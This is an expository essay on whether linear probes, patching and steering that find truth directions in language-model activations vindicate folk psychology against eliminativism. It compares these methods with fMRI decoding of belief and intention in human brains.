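# Do Truth Directions and Probed Belief Representations Vindicate Folk Psychology?

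## Folk psychology, eliminativism and reading a network's activations

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's actions by their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether it describes anything real. Some think people really have inner states that deserve the name "belief". Others expect us to conclude that beliefs don't exist, as educated people eventually did about demons and phlogiston.

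In the 2020s, research on large language models added a new kind of evidence to the dispute. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and researchers can read every number they compute. Researchers have trained small classifiers, known as probes, on these numbers, and a probe can often be used to tell whether the sentence a model is processing is true. Several groups present this as a way to find out what a model believes. If they are right, these models have belief-like states that nobody designed them to have, which would give folk psychology some support.

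The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an everyday example of folk-psychological prediction. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening, so anyone who knows this expects him to stay away. The prediction rests on a belief (that Sally will be at the party) and a desire (to avoid her). Both are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. The proposition is the state's content. The attitude and the content can vary separately. For example, Jay believes that Sally will be there, while a friend of hers may only hope so.

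Such predictions rely on rough laws. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q unless they are confused or distracted. These laws refer to the content of beliefs, since what Jay does next depends on which proposition he believes.

### What eliminativists deny

Eliminativists deny that beliefs and desires exist because they think folk psychology, the theory that posits them, is false. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland predicted that a completed neuroscience would displace folk psychology and its ontology instead of absorbing them. He complained that the theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn before they have language, that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that it fits badly with the neighbouring sciences. Stephen Stich reached a similar view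 by a different argument in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he argued that even computational psychology, which many philosophers had expected to vindicate belief, should reject categories that correspond to beliefs and desires. Horgan and Woodward put the conclusion conditionally, saying that if a mature cognitive psychology posits nothing we can identify with beliefs, then people do not have them.

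Defenders of belief can answer some of these complaints fairly easily. A theory of why people act does not have to explain sleep, and a theory that works does not have to keep changing. The complaint that folk psychology fits poorly with other sciences is harder to dismiss, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it amounts to an empirical bet about what those sciences will find. Probing experiments matter here because they let researchers look inside a system that produces intelligent-seeming behaviour and check whether anything there resembles a belief.

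Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, separated four claims that eliminativists typically make: that "belief" is a term of a common-sense theory, that the theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs, and that beliefs do not exist. The last claim does not simply follow from the others. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, yet, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) remark in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, it would be a joke to say that Copernicus showed there were no planets. Scientists did, however, conclude that caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat, does not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon know of no general rule that separates the two kinds of case. They recommend asking how deeply the old posit differs from anything in the new theory, and they admit that the answer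 is a judgement call. So finding a state in a network that is much like a belief, but not entirely like one, does not automatically favour either side.

### What a vindication would have to show

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor, a forceful defender of belief, held that vindicating common-sense psychology means showing how a respectable science could recognise states with the properties that common sense gives to the attitudes. He stipulated three such properties. The states are semantically evaluable (a belief, for example, can be true or false), they have causal powers, and the generalizations implicit in common-sense psychology, like the one about inferring q, are largely true of them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich quote the key passages in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991).

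Comfortable chairs and legally binding sales exist even though no science has a category for them, so why should the existence of beliefs depend on science? Jones and his co-authors answer on Fodor's behalf that we use attitudes such as belief to explain behaviour causally. If no science has a category for Jay's belief, then "he stayed at home because he believed Sally would be there" is false, and there is little reason to defend beliefs that explain nothing.

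Some artificial systems meet Fodor's conditions easily. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that wrap a language model in software that records observations and goals as English sentences in a file. A sentence in the file is true or false, it affects what the agent does next, and belief-desire reasoning predicts the agent's behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense. But programmers built the file to play this role, so it is little evidence about whether belief-like states arise where nobody put them. The model's activations are more interesting for that reason.

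Ramsey and his co-authors describe the commitments of common sense in a way that makes them harder to meet. They use the term "propositional modularity" for the claim that attitudes are functionally discrete and semantically interpretable, and that they help cause other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour.

Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay as they were. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Beliefs can still depend on one another, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. Semantic interpretability means that each state has a content, and that the laws of folk psychology are stated in terms of that content. One such law is that people who see a dog nearby typically come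 to believe that there is a dog nearby.

The causal claim applies to individual beliefs and desires. Suppose that Alice wants to send some e-mail, wants to talk to her research assistant, and believes that she can do either at her office. Common sense allows that she went to the office only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though she also wanted to send e-mail, and it assumes that there is a fact about which desire caused her to go. The same goes for inference. Inspector Clouseau may know two facts that each show the butler's alibi to be a lie, and may have used only one of them to reach that conclusion. Fodor's three conditions do not state this requirement outright. Ramsey and his co-authors thought that certain networks could not meet it, since a network that spreads its information over all its connections seems to have no separate part for each belief.

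All of this assumes that beliefs are inner states. Philosophers who hold that view, probably the majority, are called representationalists. Daniel Dennett held instead that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational believer, whatever goes on inside. Someone who agrees with Dennett could decide whether a language model has beliefs without examining its internals, so a probe would be at most a convenience.

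### Probing, patching and steering

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). The layer adds its results to the vector that came in, so each token accumulates a running total through the stack, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

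An activation is the vector at one layer and token while the model processes a text, and in real models it is thousands of numbers long. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Paris" in "Paris is in France" cannot reflect the words after it. Experimenters therefore often use the activation at the end of a statement, where the model has processed all of it.

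A probe is a separate, much smaller model that takes an activation as its input and outputs a guess about some property of the text. The usual kind is linear. If h is the activation, a linear probe for truth computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and w · h is the weighted sum of those numbers. b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

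Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, and that training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets a weighted sum of 2.5, so p is about 0.92. A statement with activation (−0.5, 1) gets −2, so p is about 0.12. The probe classifies the first as true and the second as false. Its classification depends only on an activation's position along the direction of w. If the activations of true and false statements separate along that direction, w gives a truth direction.

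To find w, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", labeled "True", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labeled "False". The model processes each sentence and the researchers store the activation. They then adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones, and test the result on sentences not used in training. The probe's only input is the activation. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person takes a claim to be true.

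Researchers report a probe's performance as the percentage of statements it classifies correctly or as an AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

A probe can succeed even if nothing later in the network depends on the information it detects, so researchers also change activations to test whether they affect the output. In patching, they run the model on one text, store an activation, and put it in place of the corresponding activation while the model runs on another text. For example, they might ask the model whether "Paris is in Spain" is true, swap in the activation from the same question about "Paris is in France" at one layer, and let the remaining layers run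 as usual. If the model's answer shifts from "False" towards "True", something in the swapped activation matters to the answer. Repeating the swap at other layers and tokens shows where in the network the answer depends on such information. But patching replaces the whole activation, so it also carries over everything else in it that differs between the two runs.

Steering is more selective. Researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv, and then watch the output. In the two-number example, subtracting (2, −1) from the activation of the true statement gives (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's estimate falls from 0.92 to about 0.08. Arithmetic guarantees that drop whatever the model is like, so the experiment is to see what the model does afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out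 into the rain, while pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction of falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using that activation to choose its answer.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Suppose that a probe has found a candidate. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether it is belief-like.

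- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, what the probe reads out should be mostly true. Their reason is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well.
- Coherence: the readings should be roughly consistent with one another, and should stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning. The method should also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
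- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work across subjects, for the sizes of numbers as well as the locations of cities.
- Use: the model should tend to draw on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it settles what to output.

All four requirements come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. The better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, one that makes the representation useful to the people who study the model. They allow that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would lack a single representation of truth that an outsider could find and read.

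The criteria therefore don't quite fit the older debate. Fodor and the eliminativists disagreed about whether beliefs exist, while Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is fruitful to talk about them. A failure of uniformity would be a serious problem for someone who wants to monitor a model, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether it has beliefs. Also, none of the four criteria requires that a model be able to lose one belief and keep the rest, as Henry did, so a representation could do well on all of them without showing propositional modularity.

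### The argument from probes to folk psychology

With these pieces in place, the case for vindication can be laid out as an argument.

1. Probes decode truth from a model's activations.
2. What they decode is something the model itself represents, and it is truth and no mere correlate of truth.
3. The state that does the representing is belief and not some other attitude.
4. The state is discrete and has a determinate content.
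5. The state causes the model's behaviour, and does so because of that content.

So language models have belief-like states.

6. What holds of language models in this respect bears on human beliefs.

So folk psychology is vindicated.

The first premise reports a kind of experimental result, and most of the dispute is about what can be inferred from it. According to Friedman and Duede, when a probe does well, researchers usually infer that the model represents the property the probe was trained to detect. The second premise is needed because this inference can go wrong in two ways. The information might be present without serving as a representation for the model. Or the model might represent something else that coincides with truth on the test sentences, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. Such coincidences are hard to avoid because researchers can only train and test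 on claims whose truth is already well settled.

The third premise is easy to overlook because people tend to use the word "belief" as soon as a probe works. But someone can treat a proposition as true without believing it, as when they suppose it for the sake of argument or accept it as a basis for action. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptance can guide output, appear across subjects and be fairly coherent. It could therefore pass many of the tests for belief.

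The fourth premise and part of the fifth come from propositional modularity. The fifth also claims more than that the network uses the state, at least as experimenters can currently test for use. Steering may show that pushing an activation along some direction changes the answer, but it takes more evidence to show that the answer changed because the state was about umbrellas and rain. As for the sixth premise, facts about a language model don't by themselves settle what goes on in a human head.

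Some of these premises are more secure than others, and the argument can still establish something if a later one fails. If only the first holds, probes are useful tools for outside observers but provide no evidence about belief. If the second also holds, models represent truth, which would be a considerable discovery even if no single state counted as the belief that Paris is in France. Friedman and Duede, writing in May 2026, found no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. A clear failure of the argument would not establish eliminativism either. Ramsey and his co-authors argued only that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then there are no propositional attitudes, and they left open whether it does.

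## Decodable information and representation

When researchers report that a probe reads truth from a model's activations, they may mean that the activations carry information about truth, that a simple probe can extract this information, or that the model represents statements as true or false. A successful probe directly supports the first two claims, but the third, which is the one that matters for belief, needs more evidence.

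Carrying information is an undemanding relation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the usual examples: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. One thing carries information about another when learning about the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Mutual information measures the reduction:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here Z is a statement's label, true or false, and h is the activation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If half the statements are true, H(Z) is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.6 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits of information about the label. A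 high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, since another probe might do better.

The printed sentence "Paris is in France" carries at least as much information about its own truth as any activation a model computes from it. Anyone with an atlas can decode that information, but nobody thinks the print represents whether the sentence is true. If we learn anything about the model from a probe, it is because the probe is too simple to supply the geographical facts itself.

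### How much of the work the probe does

Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned and be little evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check and tried it on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored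 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The second probe was marginally more accurate on the real task, but it could learn random labels almost as well as parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes control tasks too unlike language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that a model's representations can't help with a random task. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although a different test had suggested otherwise.

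Selectivity is a rough guide to whether a property is easy to decode from an activation, but it can't show that the rest of the network uses that information. Neuroscientists who decode brain activity face the same problem, and some of them call the inference from "decodable" to "represented" the decoder's dictum.

### Harding's three criteria

To say what is missing, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

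- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough to show that an activation carries information about a property. Showing that the system uses this information requires an intervention, as in steering, but one that reduces the information the activation carries about the property and changes as little else as possible. If the system then does its task worse, it was using that information. Because nobody knows how the later layers extract information from the activation, Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Later experiments have tested truth directions causally, with mixed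 implications for belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four criteria for belief, show in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) why it matters how a model uses information. Someone could forecast stock prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The forecasts would depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they wouldn't be his beliefs, and he would go on buying stocks according to his own bad predictions. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to produce accurate outputs, regardless of what the model itself does with the information.

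Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion for representation to explain a model's failures. Suppose that BERT, another early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can be wrong about a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this criterion out because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general.

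Whatever the right view of representation is, it must be possible for a belief to be false. Jay stays at home because he believes that Sally will be at the party, and his belief explains this just as well if she never meant to go. This creates a problem for truth probes. When a probe classifies a true statement as false, either the model has the fact wrong or the probe has misread the model, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

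### Truth and negated sentences

Even if a model represents something, what it represents may not be truth. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's measured performance depends on the dataset as well as on the probe and the model. The history of truth probes shows how much the dataset can matter.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they filled in a template from a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by taking the value from another row, such as 34. They ran the statements through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test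 topic. At the best layer, the probes' average accuracy across topics was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. When prompted to say whether the statements were true, OPT did barely better than guessing.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe had three hidden layers, so it was the flexible sort that Hewitt and Liang warn about. But when they trained the same kind of probe on BERT's activations, it reached only 54% accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the probe's success on larger models depended on something in their activations, and not just on facts the probe had learned in training.

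Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and again got good results. They then negated some of the test statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover the three layers they tested.

| What the probes had to classify | Scientific facts | Companies |
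|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on a topic absent from training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, after training on ordinary statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training that added their ordinary versions and negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that tracked truth should also have scored about 82% on the negated facts. One that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because its answers would have stayed the same while the correct answers flipped. The probes scored between these figures, so neither description fits them. The result in the last row is harder to attribute to limited training data, which by then included the un-negated version of each test statement and hundreds of negated sentences about companies.

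Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can tell them apart using only the ground, and it will then label a cow on a beach a camel. Their probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in short affirmative sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

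This counts against those probes more than against the models. Other researchers have since built probes that still work on negated statements, and recent work suggests one way a probe can fail while the information remains in the activations. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and fitted a linear probe to the activation just before the reply. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.815, but this fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *in*correct. They then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions and found a small set of directions that vary with how the model has to respond. Removing these directions from the probe raised its score on the negated question to 0.802. The original probe had evidently picked up both whether the answer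 was right and how the model had to respond.

### Searching for truth without labels

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels, which are only as accurate as the people who wrote them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a model would share this structure.

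Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). To keep the probe from just detecting the last word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability p of being true. For each question, training tries to minimise

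L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that don't add up to one. On its own it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and a confident 1 and 0 give zero. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

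Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, where its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one reply. In another test, they began the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed able to recover a model's knowledge even when its output was wrong.

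The trouble is that a great many features have the structure that CCS looks for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions will do. Let f(q) be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q).

The first term of the loss is then [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0. The second is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. This probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though it gives "Yes" for "Are cats reptiles?" and "No" for "Is Paris in France?" CCS requires only a value that flips between the two versions of a question, and one can build such a value from any binary feature of the questions.

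Adding more laws of probability would rule out some properties but would not solve the problem, because many properties other than truth would still satisfy them. Levinstein and Herrmann note, for example, that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also exactly one.

The theorem only shows that bad solutions exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might avoid them. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, training found such solutions. The probes achieved very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the minimum because the experimenters choose afterwards which of the probe's two classes to call "true". At two of the three layers they give figures for, the probe had mostly learned to tell which sentence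 contained the negation, even though the subtraction step was supposed to hide that.

Farquhar and colleagues used CCS with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. CCS did this well with ordinary prompts. To create a distraction, they then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

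The next experiment used more natural prompts. Each one introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of whether a review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In a third experiment, the model had to sort texts by topic after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Two other methods that work without labels mostly predicted the correct answer.

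Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. In the film-review experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. They also found that ordinary probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations, and CCS had found something more prominent instead.

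### Which rivals to truth survive

Labels solve the banana problem because a random word doesn't predict them, but they help much less against properties that correlate with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several such properties that a probe could have tracked on their original datasets without losing much accuracy, including being true and easy to verify online, being true and commonly believed, being accepted by the scientific community, and being believed by person X, if X is well informed.

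Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth by choosing the right statements. If a probe tracks "true and commonly believed", it will fail on true statements that few people believe. If it tracks "true or asserted in textbooks", it will fail on textbook errors. A good test set therefore needs unpopular truths as well as popular falsehoods. Azaria and Mitchell's data did not always separate truth from common belief. Their scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not unambiguously true. Labelling it "true" would reward a probe for tracking common belief. For ease of verification, long sums would be a natural choice, since researchers can compute the answers but most of them are not online.

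The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe tracks what experts accept rather than what is true. Testing this requires statements that experts have wrong, and researchers could label those only if they knew better than the experts. They could store a model's activations for an open question in mathematics and wait for someone to settle it, but this only helps if the model was in a position to know the answer.

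If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, a probe that reads its beliefs correctly should classify the misconception as true, which lowers the probe's accuracy. Data that separate truth from common opinion may therefore also separate truth from what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know, so researchers have no independent way to check whether a probe has read the model's beliefs correctly.

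One rival explanation, that probes may only be detecting odd sentences, has been tested directly. Many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements are absurd, such as the claim that zebras move by flying, and a model would assign such sentences a low probability as text. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, ACL 2025) reproduced the original results, then replaced the false statements with ones that the model scored as plausible, often as more likely than the true ones. At the best layer, average accuracy for Llama 2 fell from 83% to 74% for probes trained on the original data, and to 77% for probes trained on the new kind. A probe that only measured how likely a sentence was would have done far worse.

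In their second test, Servedio and colleagues had each model answer trivia questions ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. They trained and tested probes on these answers, which another model had marked as correct or incorrect. The probes' average accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer in both models, which makes them close to useless for catching a model's errors as it makes them. The result is weaker evidence about belief, because the test used only questions on which the model wavered, and someone who keeps changing their answer may have no belief for a probe to find.

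### Whether predicting text rewards tracking truth

None of these failures shows that models lack a representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell offered a reason to expect one. The sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. A model that registers whether a sentence is true can therefore better predict what comes next.

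Levinstein and Herrmann develop the point in reply to critics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, who argue that a system which only predicts the next word has no use for truth. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about the companies she invests in, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Tracking truth could similarly help a language model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it must. Philosophers and biologists have described conditions under which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and even conditions that favour having no beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

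This makes it plausible that a model represents truth, but the same reasoning supports rival hypotheses. People write what they believe, what their readers will accept and what their characters would say, and much of it is false. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a model of internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. To predict a flat-earther's next sentence well, for example, a model may need to represent both what the flat-earther thinks and the Earth's actual shape.

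## What decoding human brains has taught about reading beliefs

Neuroscientists were training linear classifiers on brain activity more than fifteen years before anyone trained a probe to detect truth in a language model. They have had time to find out which conclusions a successful classifier supports, and some that looked justified turned out not to be. Much of this work concerns vision. Other methods had already shown a good deal about what cells in the visual areas respond to, so researchers can check a classifier's results against those findings, but they have no comparable check for belief.

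### From a brain scan to a prediction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow it, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is about three millimetres across and, in the visual cortex, contains roughly 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* Traditional analyses average the signal over a whole region and compare the averages between conditions. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) keeps the voxels separate and looks for differences in the pattern across them.

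Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, divide decoding into three steps. Researchers first scan people many times in each of two or more conditions, such as looking at stripes tilted to the left or to the right. They then choose which voxels to analyse, often those in one anatomical region, so that each trial becomes a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Finally, they train a classifier, usually a linear one, on some of the trials and test it on the rest, repeating this until every part of the data has been used for testing. If the average accuracy is better than chance, the patterns differ between the conditions. Truth probes are built the same way, with the numbers in an activation in place of the voxels.

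Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, used the method to work out which way a set of stripes was tilted. Four people viewed stripes in eight orientations while in a scanner. Individual voxels barely distinguished between the orientations, so the decoder combined 400 voxels from the early visual areas, V1 and V2. For each orientation it computed a weighted sum of the voxels plus a constant, as a linear probe does, and it chose the orientation with the highest total. Its root-mean-square error was between 17.9 and 31.2 degrees, depending on the person, compared with 52.8 for guessing. For two participants, a decoder trained on one day worked almost as well on scans taken at least a month later. In another experiment, people attended to one of two overlapping sets of stripes. A decoder trained on single sets identified the attended one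 nearly 80% of the time, where chance was 50%.

Kamitani and Tong also checked that the decoder wasn't doing the visual processing itself. The picture on the screen contains all the information about its own orientation, just as a printed sentence carries information about its own truth. But the same kind of linear decoder could not recover the orientation from the brightness of the pixels, though a nonlinear one could in principle have done so. The linear decoder's success with brain scans therefore depended on how the visual system had processed the picture.

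Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, decoded something closer to the states of folk psychology. Eight people privately decided whether to add or subtract, and kept this in mind for up to 10.8 seconds before they saw the two numbers. They then picked from four possible answers, including the correct sum and the correct difference, and their pick revealed their decision. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay. Activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay predicted whether people would add or subtract with up to 71% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Average activity there was about the same for both intentions, so a traditional analysis would have missed the difference.

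This is impressive for a state that the participants had not yet revealed, but the decoder only had to distinguish between two options that the experimenters had set up and labelled. Haynes cautioned in Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions* that the research could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people having the kinds of thought they want to detect. Once participants started calculating, the region that had predicted their choice no longer did, and a region further back did instead.

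### Scanning people as they judge statements

The brain study most like a truth probe is by Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007), in *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*. They scanned 14 adults while they judged written statements true, false or undecidable. The statements covered mathematics, geography, word meanings, religion, ethics, general facts and the participants' own lives, because the researchers wanted to find differences in brain activity that did not depend on the topic.

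According to UCLA Health's summary, *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, belief and disbelief differed mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain along the midline that is linked to emotion and reward. Disbelief especially engaged parts of the cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. With uncertainty, the signal was stronger in the anterior cingulate cortex and weaker in the caudate, which is involved in movement. Ethical and mathematical beliefs produced similar patterns, and Harris suggested that accepting or rejecting a statement may rely on a "content-neutral" process.

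If Harris is right, people have something like a truth direction, a difference in brain activity between acceptance and rejection that is the same for "two plus two equals four" as for "George Bush is President". Because this signal is content-neutral, it shows at most that a person accepts the statement they are reading. The experimenter knows what the person believes only from knowing which statement is on the screen. The same is true of a truth probe. A score of 0.92 at the end of "Paris is in France" classifies the statement as true, but it doesn't identify anything in the model that is about Paris. Evidence that a state has a determinate content has to come from elsewhere.

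The study also compared averages over many judgements, and UCLA Health claimed only that scanners might "one day" distinguish these states reliably in real time. Even the averages are hard to interpret. Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, point out that Harris and his co-authors did not measure how certain people were of their answers, so they could not separate belief from certainty. In their own experiment, 27 people judged whether words such as "lazy" applied to themselves, to someone close to them or to Angela Merkel, and then rated their certainty. On average they were 75% certain when they judged a statement true and 70% certain when they judged it false. The gap is small, but it means that comparing belief with disbelief may partly be comparing more certain judgements with less certain ones.

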